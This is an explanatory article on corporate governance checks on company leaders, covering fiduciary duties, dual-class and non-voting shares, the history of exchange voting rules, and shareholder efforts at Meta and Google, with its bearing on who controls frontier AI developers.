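# Founder control, dual-class shares and the limits of corporate governance checks on AI companies

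## How is a company's leadership supposed to be held in check?

Corporate governance is the set of laws, stock-exchange rules and customs that determine who runs a company, and who can overrule or replace them. In the United States, most of these rules come from the states. State law fixes the rights of shareholders against directors, while federal law mainly adds disclosure requirements, according to Thompson's *Preemption and Federalism in Corporate Governance*. Delaware's law matters far more than any other state's because roughly 65% of the companies in the S&P 500 index have their legal home there, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Governance*. A company can incorporate there while doing nearly all its business elsewhere.

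### The chain of authority

Shareholders elect the board of directors. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, who runs the business day to day with the other officers. *Functions And Powers Of Directors*, a legal textbook chapter, describes this structure as a triangle with the shareholders at its base.

Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute, in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, places "the business and affairs" of every company under its board's direction, unless the statute or the company's charter (its founding document) provides otherwise. The bylaws or the board determine how the company chooses its officers, and *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language legal guide, includes hiring and firing executives among the board's business decisions.

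Shareholders therefore cannot order a chief executive to drop a project, or dismiss one who refuses, but they can change the board. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any or all directors without giving a reason. But if directors serve staggered terms, with only part of the board up for election each year, shareholders need cause to remove a director unless the charter provides otherwise. And if one class of shares has the right to elect a particular director, only that class can remove that director without cause.

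On a board of nine, five directors make a quorum, and three of those five can carry a decision unless the charter or bylaws require more. A chief executive's job may therefore depend on a few directors, who in turn depend on whoever casts most of the votes in a board election. If the chief executive personally holds most of the votes, usually through shares that carry extra votes, those directors keep their seats only as long as the chief executive wants them there.

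### Voting, selling and suing

The Congressional Research Service lists three main rights of shareholders: to vote on a limited range of matters, to sell their shares, and to sue. Dissatisfied shareholders can use each right to put a different kind of pressure on a company's leadership.

In an ordinary year, the shareholder vote puts little pressure on management, because the board nominates one candidate for each seat and the shareholders approve them. The pressure comes from the possibility that a dissident will nominate rival candidates and ask the other shareholders to vote for them. Activist funds specialise in this. They typically buy a few per cent of a company, announce what they think management is doing wrong, and try to win over the large institutional investors. *A Long View of Shareholder Power* (2015) reports that activists had won board seats and sometimes whole boards, forced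 companies to pay special dividends, and pushed them to sell major operating units. Chief executives who have watched this happen at a competitor have a reason to listen to shareholders before a fund targets their own company.

Selling works less directly. One investor's sale changes nothing for management, but if many sell, the share price falls. Executives who hold shares lose money, and the company has to issue more shares to raise the same amount of capital. The company also becomes cheaper to buy. A bidder who believes the business would be worth more under other managers can offer shareholders more than the market price, acquire a majority of the shares, elect a new board and have that board replace the chief executive. In theory, this takeover threat disciplines even managers who never receive a bid. But it works only if the shares on sale carry enough votes to elect a board, so a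 founder who holds most of the votes can refuse any bidder.

An index fund has to hold the companies in its index, whatever it thinks of their managers. *Stockholder Meetings and Voting for Directors*, part of an online law textbook from Open Casebook, points out that selling is often not an option for such shareholders. To challenge management, they have to vote or go to court.

The main tool in court is the derivative suit, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors or controlling shareholder. It exists because a board will seldom choose to sue itself. Open Casebook uses the definition from *Aronson v. Lewis*, a 1984 Delaware Supreme Court case, which describes the suit as both an action to compel the company to sue and the company's own action against the people liable to it. For example, if directors sold a company warehouse to the chief executive's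 brother at half its value, a shareholder could sue them for the difference, and the money would go back to the company. Evidence can be hard to get because the people under suspicion control the files, so Delaware also lets shareholders inspect a company's books and records for "any proper purpose".

Small shareholders have less access to these tools than this outline suggests. In an October 2026 post on CLS Blue Sky Blog, Christina Sautter and Aditya Baheti observe that whether a shareholder may submit a proposal, examine records or file a derivative suit at an American company now depends on how much stock they own.

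### What courts ask of directors

A lawsuit has to be based on a duty that someone has broken. Directors owe the company and its shareholders fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with care and loyalty. A director breaks the duty of loyalty if, for example, they learn in a board meeting that the company is about to buy a piece of land and quietly buy it first to resell at a profit.

The duty of care is much weaker in practice. It requires directors to inform themselves before deciding and to read critically what management gives them. But the State of Delaware explains that courts typically intervene only over gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do, and that a company's charter may excuse directors from paying damages even then. The charter cannot excuse them from paying damages for disloyalty.

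Officers and controlling shareholders also owe duties, though not always the same ones. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a case about Meta in Delaware's Court of Chancery, Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) writes that a controller who takes over the board's work and substitutes their own wishes for the board's has the duties of a director. He holds a controller who only votes their shares to a lighter duty not to harm the company or its minority shareholders knowingly or through gross negligence.

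How strictly a court examines a decision often matters more than the wording of the duty. Under the default standard, the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted properly and do not second-guess their decisions. If an informed board with no personal stake in the matter spends billions on data centres that then stand empty, shareholders have no claim for their losses. The State of Delaware defends this on the ground that shareholders would not want directors to avoid risks for fear of a lawsuit. The law firm Kennedys, in *Reinforcing the shield*, sees a trend in recent rulings toward applying the rule more favourably to directors.

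Courts can set that presumption aside when there is a conflict of interest. Under the strictest review, called entire fairness, those with the conflict must prove that both the process and the price were fair. Match Group, the dating-app company, had a controlling shareholder with 24.9% of the common stock and 98.2% of the votes, according to the law firm Cooley. In that company's case, the Delaware Supreme Court held in April 2024 that entire fairness applies when a controlling shareholder is on both sides of a deal and receives a benefit that the other shareholders do not share. In 2025, Delaware's legislature gave controlling shareholders easier ways to avoid the test.

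Neither standard gives a court a say over strategy itself. A judge can undo a deal that enriches the chief executive at the company's expense. But a shareholder lawsuit poses little threat to a chief executive who sincerely pursues a reckless plan, if an informed board approved it and the executive has nothing personal to gain from it.

### The controlled-company exemption

Stock exchanges add their own requirements. The NYSE requires most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, meaning people with no material relationship to the company. At these companies, only independent directors may sit on the committees that nominate directors and set executive pay. The NYSE exempts controlled companies, those in which one person, group or company holds more than 50% of the votes for directors, from both requirements. A controlled company must still have an independent audit committee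 and disclose that it is using the exemption. Nasdaq has a similar exemption, described in a notice from the federal securities regulator, the SEC (2009), but still requires independent directors to meet on their own.

Meta fits the definition. Laster records that Mark Zuckerberg's shares, only 13.6% of the company's equity, give him "hard majority control". Such a company may have a board on which most directors are not independent. If it chooses to keep an independent majority, the directors' independence is still limited, because the controller can decline to re-elect anyone who proves troublesome. The exemption lifts the independence rules at the companies where other shareholders have the least power to make up for their absence.

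### Whom the checks protect

These checks exist mainly for investors, so employees, customers and the public benefit from them only where their interests coincide with the shareholders'. Strine (2010), a Delaware judge who later became the state's chief justice, wrote that the primary goal of a for-profit corporation is to generate durable wealth for its stockholders. He stressed the word "durable", so he was not arguing for chasing the next quarter's earnings.

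The shareholder James McRitchie tested the limits of this idea in a complaint against Meta. He argued that most of Meta's investors are diversified institutions whose returns depend on the whole economy, so its directors should owe them a duty not to profit by damaging that economy. He drew on press reports of internal company documents, including findings that heavier Instagram use worsened body-image problems for one in three teenage girls. He also contrasted the $5 billion that Meta's board cited as spending on safety with the $44 billion the company spent buying back its own shares in 2021.

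Laster had to assume that the allegations were true, but he still dismissed the case. He held that directors owe their duties to the company and to its shareholders as holders of that company's stock. Economists call harm to outsiders a negative externality, and he pointed to regulation, taxes and subsidies as the ways the law can deal with it. He also noted that a company could write a different duty into its charter.

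The ruling concerns what boards must do. They keep some freedom to reduce such harms voluntarily, as the title of CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) indicates, although the post raises the concern that Laster's broad phrasing casts doubt on this freedom. But directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider other people's interests only to the extent that doing so also benefits shareholders financially, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).

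Fiduciary duty gives the public one indirect protection. Directors may not break the law to make money, and they must make good-faith efforts to see that the company complies with regulations. The duty reinforces existing law but adds very little where legislators have not yet acted.

Since 2013, Delaware has offered an alternative called the public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholder returns, the interests of people the company affects, and a public purpose stated in its charter. MPower Financing, whose stated mission is to help international students pay for their studies, uses this legal form, as do OpenAI and Anthropic. The public cannot enforce the balancing duty. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the people affected or to the beneficiaries of the public purpose. Only shareholders can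 sue over the balance, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its shareholders.

A dispute at MPower led to the Court of Chancery's first ruling on what directors of a public benefit corporation owe shareholders when control changes hands. Short of cash, the company accepted a rescue loan from two lenders who already owned about a quarter of its common stock. The lenders could convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with a valuation of $15.50 in 2021, and could thereby raise their stake to around 85%. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the directors responsible had not looked hard enough for a better offer. In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must run a process reasonably designed to get the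 best price. The court held in July 2026 that this rule does not bind a public benefit corporation, and it dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had challenged only the financial side of the decision. Cooley notes that the directors won without any finding that they had balanced the three interests.

The form gives directors a better legal defence for putting safety ahead of profit than they would have in an ordinary company. But the people a board puts at risk cannot sue it for failing to put safety first, and shareholders lose one of their means of holding the board to account.

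### Why this matters for AI

A few people lead the frontier developers, which build some of the most capable AI models, including Sam Altman at OpenAI, Dario Amodei at Anthropic, Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. They have a large say in which systems their companies train, when to release them, what safeguards to attach and which customers or governments to serve. If they decide badly, much of the harm may fall on people who own no shares and have no standing in any of the procedures above. Even investors' checks are weaker at several of these companies than the standard account implies. SpaceX's 2026 listing documents provide for shares with ten votes each, most of which Musk will own. Reuters' *From Meta to SpaceX* (2026) lists Meta and Google's parent Alphabet among the other companies with more than one class of shares. OpenAI's board used its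 legal power to dismiss Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he was back in the job within days.

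## How do founders keep control with a minority of the shares?

Founders who control a listed company usually do so through a dual-class structure. The public buys shares with one vote each, while the founder and other insiders hold super-voting shares, usually with ten votes each. Both kinds normally carry the same cash-flow rights, meaning the same claim on profits and on the proceeds if the company is sold. The term "dual-class" also covers companies with three or more classes of shares.

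### The arithmetic of extra votes

Suppose that a fraction *a* of all the shares carries *k* votes each and the rest carry one. If we count all the shares together as 1, the super-voting shares have *ka* votes and the others have 1 − *a*. The super-voting holders' share of the vote is therefore:

*ka* / (*ka* + 1 − *a*)

Suppose insiders own a fraction *a* of the shares, with *k* votes per share, and outsiders own the rest, with one vote per share. Insiders have a majority of the votes when *ka* is greater than 1 − *a*, which means when *a* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). If insiders have ten votes per share, that threshold is 1/11, or about 9.1%, so they keep their majority as long as outsiders own fewer than ten shares for each insider share.

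Super-voting shares usually carry between ten and 20 times the votes of ordinary shares, and in rare cases 50 times, according to Cooley. If nobody else holds super-voting shares, a founder needs 4.8% of the company's shares for a majority of the votes at 20 to one, and 2.0% at 50 to one. A 13.6% stake, the size of Zuckerberg's in Meta, would carry 61% of the votes at ten to one. Someone with most of the votes but a small part of the cash-flow rights is called a small-minority controller.

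The formula treats the super-voting holders as one bloc, but founders often share the class with early investors. Super-voting shares typically convert to one-vote shares when sold, so each sale by another holder reduces the total number of votes and gives the founder a larger percentage of them. At SpaceX, ten-vote shares convert when their holders sell them unless the buyer is Musk, according to Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026).

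In a hypothetical company with 100 million shares, the founder starts with 30 million ten-vote shares and early investors hold another 20 million.

| Event | Founder's ten-vote shares (millions) | Others' ten-vote shares (millions) | One-vote shares (millions) | Founder's part of all shares | Founder's part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company lists | 30 | 20 | 50 | 30% | 54.5% |
| Year 3: early investors sell out | 30 | 0 | 70 | 30% | 81.1% |
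| Year 5: founder sells 12 million | 18 | 0 | 82 | 18% | 68.7% |
| Year 7: company issues 20 million new one-vote shares | 18 | 0 | 102 | 15% | 63.8% |
| Year 10: founder sells 6 million | 12 | 0 | 108 | 10% | 52.6% |

By year 10 the founder has sold three-fifths of the original stake but can still decide any vote that requires a simple majority. The founder can sell only about 1.1 million more shares before losing that majority. The founder's voting power peaks in year 3, without the founder buying any shares, because the early investors' departure eliminates 180 million votes. With one vote per share, the founder would have started with 30% of the votes and ended with 10%.

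*The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) puts Musk's share of SpaceX's cash-flow rights at about 42% and his share of the votes at more than 80%. If nearly all his shares carry ten votes each and the other insiders sell first, he could sell more than three-quarters of his stake and keep a majority of the votes.

Founders can also raise cash or pass on shares without triggering conversion. According to Cooley, the usual exceptions in company charters include transfers to trusts the holder controls and pledges of shares as collateral. A founder can therefore borrow against super-voting shares and keep voting them. Some charters let holders pass the shares to family members, which led Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, to speak of "corporate royalty" in 2018. Other charters contain a sunset clause, which ends the extra votes after a set time, after a specified event,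 or when the holder's stake falls below a set level.

### Control that depends less on the founder's stake

Companies issue stock continually, to pay employees and to buy other businesses, and every new voting share dilutes the founder's votes. Non-voting shares don't. If a fraction *n* of all the shares has no vote, the fraction of the equity a founder needs for a majority of the votes drops from 1/(*k* + 1) to (1 − *n*)/(*k* + 1). With ten-vote shares and half the company in non-voting stock, about 4.5% is enough. If the invented company had issued non-voting shares in year 7, the founder would still have dropped to 15% of the equity but would have kept 68.7% of the votes.

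Google created a non-voting class years after listing, and Snap sold the public only non-voting shares when it listed. Anthropic instead uses non-voting shares to raise money from large corporate investors without giving them a vote. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon and Google hold some of Anthropic's non-voting shares. Those shares gain a vote if an unaffiliated buyer acquires them.

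A company can go further and create a single share with a fixed percentage of the votes. If that percentage is 50.1%, the share always carries more votes than all the others combined, however many the company issues. The share doesn't need to include any claim on profits, and its holders would keep their majority of the votes even if they sold or gave away every other share they own. Anthropic's listing documents provide for a share of this kind, which its seven co-founders hold through a jointly owned company.

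Both devices work through the general shareholder vote. A charter can instead let one class of shares elect certain directors on its own. In SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of its listing documents, the ten-vote class can elect a majority of the board. The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), a group that represents large shareholders, objected that this class could elect and remove 51% of the directors for as long as a single ten-vote share existed. With this right, the invented founder could sell down to 5% of the shares, with about 34% of the votes, and still pick five of the nine directors. Other shareholders could then defeat the founder in an ordinary vote but could not take over the board. A company can also give a class right to someone other than a founder, as Anthropic has done with a trust that elects most of its directors.

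Voting agreements are contracts in which shareholders promise to vote the same way, or as one of them directs. Three co-founders who each hold 18% of the votes have a 54% majority if they vote together. Buyers also use these agreements, often asking the main shareholders to commit their votes to a merger in advance. If a dual-class company's charter treats handing over voting power as a transfer, that promise could turn the super-voting shares into ordinary ones just before the vote. Cooley therefore recommends an explicit exception for voting agreements connected with a change of control.

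All these instruments determine who picks the board, but they leave the board its power to dismiss the chief executive. Directors of an ordinary controlled company can therefore still dismiss a founder, though the founder could then vote them out. A charter can also take away this power from the board. Under a clause described in SpaceX's filing, only holders of the ten-vote shares can dismiss Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, according to a Reuters report carried by the Deccan Chronicle. Musk holds most of those shares, so they cannot dismiss him without his vote.

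### How American rules came to allow unequal votes

State law has long treated one vote per share as a default that a company may change in its charter. The main obstacle to unequal votes was the New York Stock Exchange. *The Short Life and Resurrection of SEC Rule 19C-4* (Bainbridge, 1991) traces the exchange's policy to a scandal over the carmaker Dodge Brothers. In 1925, the exchange agreed to list Dodge, which had sold $130 million of bonds, preferred stock and non-voting common shares to the public. An investment bank controlled the company through voting shares that had cost it only $2.25 million. William Ripley, a Harvard economist, called non-voting stock the "crowning infamy" of a campaign to disenfranchise investors.

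The New York Stock Exchange announced in January 1926 that it would give "careful thought to the matter of voting control", and in 1940 it adopted a flat rule against listing non-voting common stock, though it made a few exceptions, most prominently for Ford in 1956. The rule was probably not the only reason unequal voting rights became rare, since the Great Depression had already ended many such arrangements. One survey that Bainbridge cites found only 30 companies with non-voting or dual-class common stock on American markets between 1940 and 1978.

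Hostile takeovers revived unequal voting in the 1980s. A listed company would keep its existing one-vote shares and give all its shareholders new ten-vote shares as a dividend. Shareholders received the new shares in proportion to their holdings, which looked even-handed, but they had to convert them into one-vote shares before selling. As other investors sold, managers who kept their ten-vote shares gained a larger portion of the votes without investing more money. Of 44 listed companies that adopted unequal voting between 1962 and 1984, 37 did so after January 1980.

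In 1984, General Motors announced a second class of common stock with half a vote per share, which broke the NYSE's rule. The exchange declined to enforce the rule, and two years later the NYSE (1986) asked the SEC for permission to relax it. The SEC responded in July 1988 with Rule 19c-4, which barred exchanges from listing any company that took action to nullify, restrict or disparately reduce the voting rights of its existing common shareholders, even if those shareholders had approved the change. The SEC reasoned that scattered shareholders might vote for a plan that harmed them, because none of them had enough at stake to organise against it. Bainbridge thinks the real problem was a conflict of interest, since managers were proposing plans that protected their own jobs.

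The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, challenged the rule and won. In *The Business Roundtable v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1990), the D.C. Circuit accepted that the SEC could amend exchange rules to further the purposes of the federal securities statute. The SEC argued that Congress had wanted fair shareholder voting rights, citing its own power over proxy voting, the process by which shareholders vote without attending a meeting. The court replied that Congress had mainly wanted shareholders to receive honest information before they voted, and that states govern how a company divides power among its shareholders. If the SEC could use access to stock markets to dictate that division, the judges saw nothing to stop it from writing a federal corporate law on directors, quorums and mergers as well.

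The court took no position on whether equal voting was a good idea, but an adviser at Institutional Shareholder Services told the Los Angeles Times that the ruling was "a dark day in corporate governance".

Much of the rule survived anyway. An SEC commissioner recalled in a 1991 speech that the NYSE had adopted the exact text of Rule 19c-4 as its own listing policy while the lawsuit was pending. After encouragement from the SEC's chairman, the NYSE, the American Stock Exchange and Nasdaq's parent body agreed on a common and somewhat looser version, which became the basis of the present rules. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval to Rule Changes* (1994) sets out how it works:

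- A company may list with unequal votes, because it has no public shareholders yet who could lose anything. It may generally issue more shares of the same classes later.
- A listed company may add a new class with fewer votes than its existing shares, because buyers of that class know what they are getting.
- A listed company may not add a new class with more votes than its existing shares, or tempt holders to swap their shares for ones with fewer votes.
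- Foreign companies may follow the law of their home country.

Rule 19c-4 had also allowed companies to list with unequal voting rights. Even if the SEC had won in court, founders could still have taken their companies public with ten-vote shares, as Zuckerberg and Musk later did. Both the old rule and the present policy restrict changes to voting rights after the public has bought shares.

This makes the listing a founder's one good opportunity to create super-voting shares. Tesla, which Musk also runs, went public with a single class of shares. Adams and Ferreira quote him telling investors in 2025 that he was not comfortable "building a robot army" at Tesla if shareholder advisers could then get him ousted. The policy bars Tesla from creating a super-voting class for him now, so he can gain votes only by getting more shares.

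The NYSE enforced the policy in 1999 against a shareholder with about 56% of the votes in a listed company, who wanted to swap one-vote preferred stock for more of its 30-vote common stock. The company planned to pay for acquisitions with new shares, and he did not want to fall below 50%. The exchange refused to allow the swap because its main purpose was to entrench him. In 1998, it had stopped another company from making its listed 20-vote shares convertible into one-vote shares. It feared that public holders would convert to sell at a better price, leaving insiders with a growing percentage of the votes. The same thing happens at the invented company in year 3, but the exchange does not object if a founder writes conversion into the charter before listing.

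The exchange can also be lenient. In 1996, it let an investor put $45 million into a struggling company in return for about 38% of the votes and the right to elect most of the board for five years. The company had approached more than 95 possible investors and received one offer.

### How common unequal votes have become

Adams and Ferreira find that the proportion of American initial public offerings (IPOs, a company's first sale of shares to the public) with unequal votes rose from about 10% in 2000 to about 35% in 2025. In *Initial Public Offerings*, Ritter (2026) reports a larger rise, from 6.6% in 2000 to 41.1% (37 out of 90) in 2025. Ritter is a finance professor at the University of Florida, and his database is the standard source on the subject. Adams and Ferreira take their dual-class labels from it, so the two sets of figures differ mostly because they cover different offerings.

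Two of the differences probably matter most. First, Adams and Ferreira exclude companies with an "UP-C" structure, in which the founders hold votes in the listed company but keep their economic stake in a partnership beneath it. These companies usually have a second class of shares, so excluding them lowers Adams and Ferreira's figure. Ritter does not list them among his exclusions. Second, Adams and Ferreira include businesses that went public by merging with a SPAC, a shell company that lists first and then looks for a business to buy. SPACs often have more than one class of shares, so including these businesses raises the figure. Ritter excludes offerings that bundle shares with other securities, as SPAC listings usually do.

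The second difference would explain why Adams and Ferreira's figures are not always lower than Ritter's. They put the proportion near 40% in 2020 and 2021, at the height of a SPAC boom, while Ritter puts it at 20% and 33%. For 2013 to 2025, they find 25.9%, and Ritter's yearly counts give 22.8%. With no exclusions, Adams and Ferreira get 41.6% for the same years.

The rise appears in every version, but the 2025 figure warrants some caution. Ritter's proportion was only 22.2% in 2024, and in a year with 90 offerings, a handful of companies can shift it by several percentage points.

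Dual-class structures are more common among large companies and, since about 2015, among technology companies. In Adams and Ferreira's data, dual-class companies made up about 40% of offerings at the 2020–21 peak but nearly 60% of their combined market value. The proportion of venture-backed technology companies listing with unequal votes rose from 5.3% in 2000–2012 to 38.8% in 2013–2025. Adams and Ferreira state that most technology offerings from 2020 to 2025 were dual-class, but Ritter's counts for those years come to 45%, so "nearly half" is safer. By value, dual-class companies were a clear majority in 2025, at close to 95% of the technology total.

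Not all controllers are founders. When Intel listed its subsidiary Mobileye in 2022, it kept all the ten-vote shares and roughly 99% of the votes. But *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) found that founders account for most of the increase in dual-class IPOs, and that founder-controlled dual-class companies made up 18% of all IPOs in 2017–2019. The post attributes this to bargaining power, since founders can demand more control when capital is plentiful and investors compete to fund promising companies.

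Adams and Ferreira also cite Libson and Hannes (2025), who argue instead that founders turned to dual-class shares as other defences weakened. Large investors pressed established companies to give up staggered boards and similar protections, while activist funds became better at winning board seats. A dual-class charter withstands both pressures because shareholders cannot undo it without the controller's consent. This explanation is compatible with the first, which concerns founders' ability to get dual-class shares rather than their reasons for wanting them.

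Even so, most founders take their companies public without extra votes. Adams and Ferreira's data include 993 companies that went public between 2000 and 2025 with a founder as chief executive, and 219 of them (22%) had a dual-class structure.

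## What have outside shareholders been able to do at Meta and Google?

Mark Zuckerberg holds most of Meta's votes. At Google's parent company, Alphabet, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have a majority only if they vote together, and neither has run the company since 2019. Outside shareholders at both companies have voted by large margins for equal voting rights, but the proposals still failed. They have had somewhat more success with lawsuits, and a collapse in Meta's share price in 2022 seems to have led Zuckerberg to change some of his plans.

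### Votes at Meta

Meta's public shareholders own Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Zuckerberg owns 99.8% of the Class B shares, which carry ten. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) puts his share of the votes at 60.8%. His 341.8 million Class B shares are about 13.5% of all Meta's shares and so carry about 13.5% of the cash-flow rights. If Meta issued no new stock, he could sell about 110 million of them, nearly a third, before losing his voting majority.

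Shareholders have repeatedly proposed moving to one vote per share. In 2026, the pension plan of NorthStar Asset Management, an investment firm, proposed phasing out unequal voting rights over seven years. The proposal was nonbinding, so the board could have ignored it even if it had passed. The table shows vote totals in millions, excluding abstentions, from Meta's *Form 8-K* (2025) and Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026).

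| Equal-voting proposal | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for | 1,286.6 | 1,312.7 |
| Votes against | 3,701.6 | 3,647.7 |
| Support overall | 25.8% | 26.5% |
| Class B votes at the meeting | 3,428.7 | 3,423.1 |
| Votes against, minus Class B | 273.0 | 224.6 |
| Support without Class B | 82.5% | 85.4% |

Meta doesn't publish results by class, so the last two rows assume that every Class B share voted against. That assumption can't be far wrong, because the Class A shares at the 2026 meeting carried only 1.76 billion votes, so more than half of the 3.65 billion votes against must have come from Class B. *Meta AGM Results*, a post in the Mr. CorpGov newsletter, subtracts only Zuckerberg's own votes and gets 85.2% for 2026. NorthStar claims 88% support from outside shareholders in 2025, which is higher than the filed totals suggest.

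Subtracting the same votes also changes the majority on other questions. In 2025, Meta's new stock plan for employees passed, although about 79% of the votes outside Class B opposed it. Around 93% of those votes also favoured an annual advisory vote on executive pay, but Zuckerberg's votes secured the three-year interval that the board preferred. When a shareholder proposed annual votes in 2026, one of the board's reasons for opposing them was that "shareholders approved a three-year frequency" the year before. John Elkann, a director who had missed more than a quarter of his meetings, won re-election in 2026 with 82.7% of the vote, but only 44.6% without Zuckerberg's votes.

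The Illinois state treasurer and a Schroders fund asked Meta to publish vote results by share class, which would make this arithmetic unnecessary. ICCR (2026), a coalition of faith-based and other investors, published a letter supporting the proposal and pointed out that it would not change voting rights. The board replied that its existing disclosures were sufficient. The proposal received 20.1% of the vote overall and about 65% excluding Zuckerberg's votes.

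### The non-voting shares Zuckerberg gave up

Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, pledged in December 2015 to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lives. He would eventually have lost his majority of the votes by doing so. In April 2016, Facebook, as Meta was then called, proposed a new class of non-voting shares and planned to give every shareholder two of them for each share they held. Zuckerberg could then give away or sell the non-voting shares and keep his shares that carry ten votes each.

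A committee of three independent directors negotiated the terms of the plan with Zuckerberg. Shareholders approved it that June, with Zuckerberg's votes deciding the result, and a group of investors sued in Delaware's Court of Chancery. They argued that the plan gave Zuckerberg lasting control at a much lower cost, and that he had paid the other shareholders nothing for this benefit. Their lawyers obtained text messages that one committee member, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, sent Zuckerberg during the committee's calls, coaching him and telling him which arguments weren't working.

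The case was due for trial before Vice Chancellor Laster in September 2017, and Zuckerberg was expected to testify. Days before the trial, Facebook dropped the plan. Zuckerberg said the share price had risen so much that he could fund his philanthropy and still keep voting control for 20 years or more.

This is the clearest victory outside shareholders have won against Zuckerberg, but when the plan was dropped they also lost the sunset clause the committee had obtained, which would have converted his super-voting shares if he stopped leading the company. Almost a decade later he still has a majority of the votes, helped by Meta's large buybacks of its one-vote shares. Andreessen is still on the board, which classes him as independent, and in 2026 he received 87% of the votes not held by Zuckerberg.

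### The privacy lawsuit

In 2018, the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. The following year, Facebook paid the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator, a $5 billion penalty for breaking an earlier privacy agreement. Shareholders brought a derivative suit against Zuckerberg and other current and former directors and officers. They alleged that the board had knowingly let the company violate the agreement and had overpaid the FTC to spare Zuckerberg from being named personally. They wanted the defendants to reimburse the company for about $8 billion in fines and costs.

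The trial opened in July 2025, and the parties settled on its second day, before Zuckerberg or Andreessen had testified. That November, they disclosed that the settlement was for $190 million, to be paid to Meta. NorthStar describes it as the second-largest settlement on record in a derivative suit over board oversight. But it was 2.4% of what the shareholders had sought, and less than 0.1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Zuckerberg kept his votes and both his posts, and because of the settlement, the court did not have to rule on whether the directors had failed in their duties.

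### Virtual reality, AI and the share price

Under the business judgment rule, shareholders who disliked Zuckerberg's spending on virtual reality could not expect a judge to stop it. In 2022, Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's headsets and smart glasses, lost $13.7 billion. That October, Brad Gerstner, whose fund Altimeter Capital owned Meta shares, published an open letter asking Zuckerberg to:

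- cut staff costs by at least 20%;
- cut capital spending by at least $5 billion a year;
- limit spending on the "metaverse", his planned virtual world, to $5 billion a year.

Two days later, Meta forecast another large rise in spending, and its shares fell by about a quarter in a day. In November, Zuckerberg announced 11,000 job cuts, about 13% of the workforce. He called 2023 the "year of efficiency", cut another 10,000 jobs and reduced planned capital spending. The share price nearly tripled that year.

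Gerstner did not have the votes to force any of this. But a falling share price reduced Zuckerberg's own wealth and hurt Meta as an employer, since much of its employees' pay is in stock. The share price may not have been the only cause, though. Meta's advertising revenue was shrinking, and Amazon and Microsoft, where no founder holds super-voting shares, cut thousands of jobs in the same months.

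Zuckerberg also rejected the request that mattered most to the company's direction. Reality Labs lost $16.1 billion in 2023 and more in each of the next two years. In 2025, it accounted for 18% of Meta's $117.7 billion in costs, or about $21 billion. Meta cut jobs in the division in January 2026, but by then Zuckerberg had shifted his focus to AI and wanted to move money from virtual reality to wearable devices.

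Meta cut costs in 2022, but it has kept increasing its spending on AI even after its share price fell. In October 2025, after Meta raised its spending forecasts, its shares lost $214 billion in value, according to NorthStar. Three months later, Meta forecast capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026, compared with $72 billion in 2025. Meta has $83 billion in annual operating income and doesn't need to sell new shares to pay for most of its plans, so a lower share price restrains it less than it would a start-up. The 2022 episode shows that investors can sometimes get a controller to cut costs, but they have not been able to make Zuckerberg abandon a technology he believes in.

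### The 2004 letter

Google's 2004 listing documents included a letter in which co-founder Larry Page told prospective investors that Google was not a conventional company and did not intend to become one. He wrote that a management team distracted by short-term targets was "as pointless as a dieter stepping on a scale every half hour", and argued that outside pressure often tempts companies to sacrifice long-term opportunities to meet quarterly expectations.

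Page promised to back risky projects, such as one with a 10% chance of earning a billion dollars. On average, such a project would earn $100 million, so it can be worth funding even though it will probably fail. But a manager who has to defend each year's results may well turn it down. Super-voting shares would let the founders make many such bets and wait for the few that succeeded.

In the letter, Page told new investors that they would share fully in Google's economic future but would have little ability to influence its strategy through their votes. He wrote that newspaper companies such as the New York Times had similar structures to protect their editorial independence, and he compared Google's responsibility for accurate information with theirs. He also wrote that Google would do good things for the world even if that meant giving up some short-term gains. The share structure did not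 oblige the founders to keep that promise, so investors and the public had to trust them.

### How Google added non-voting shares

By 2012, Google was issuing so much stock to employees that the founders could foresee losing their majority. They proposed giving every shareholder one new non-voting Class C share for each share they held. The company would then use Class C shares for employee pay and acquisitions. The proposal passed, but mainly because of insiders' ten-vote shares, according to a statement by NorthStar and its co-sponsor in Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026).

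A public pension fund from Brockton, Massachusetts, then led a class action in Delaware, which the parties settled in June 2013, just before the trial. The settlement let Google issue the shares but required it to compensate shareholders if Class C traded more than 1% below the voting Class A over its first year. The gap exceeded 1%, and in 2015 Google itself paid about $522 million, although the new shares protected the founders' control.

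The founders had also agreed to give up one super-voting share for each Class C share they sold, and the settlement made that rule harder to waive. Brin's holdings still fit the rule, with 358.9 million super-voting shares according to the proxy statement and about 360 million Class C shares according to Alphabet's *SEC Form 4* (2026).

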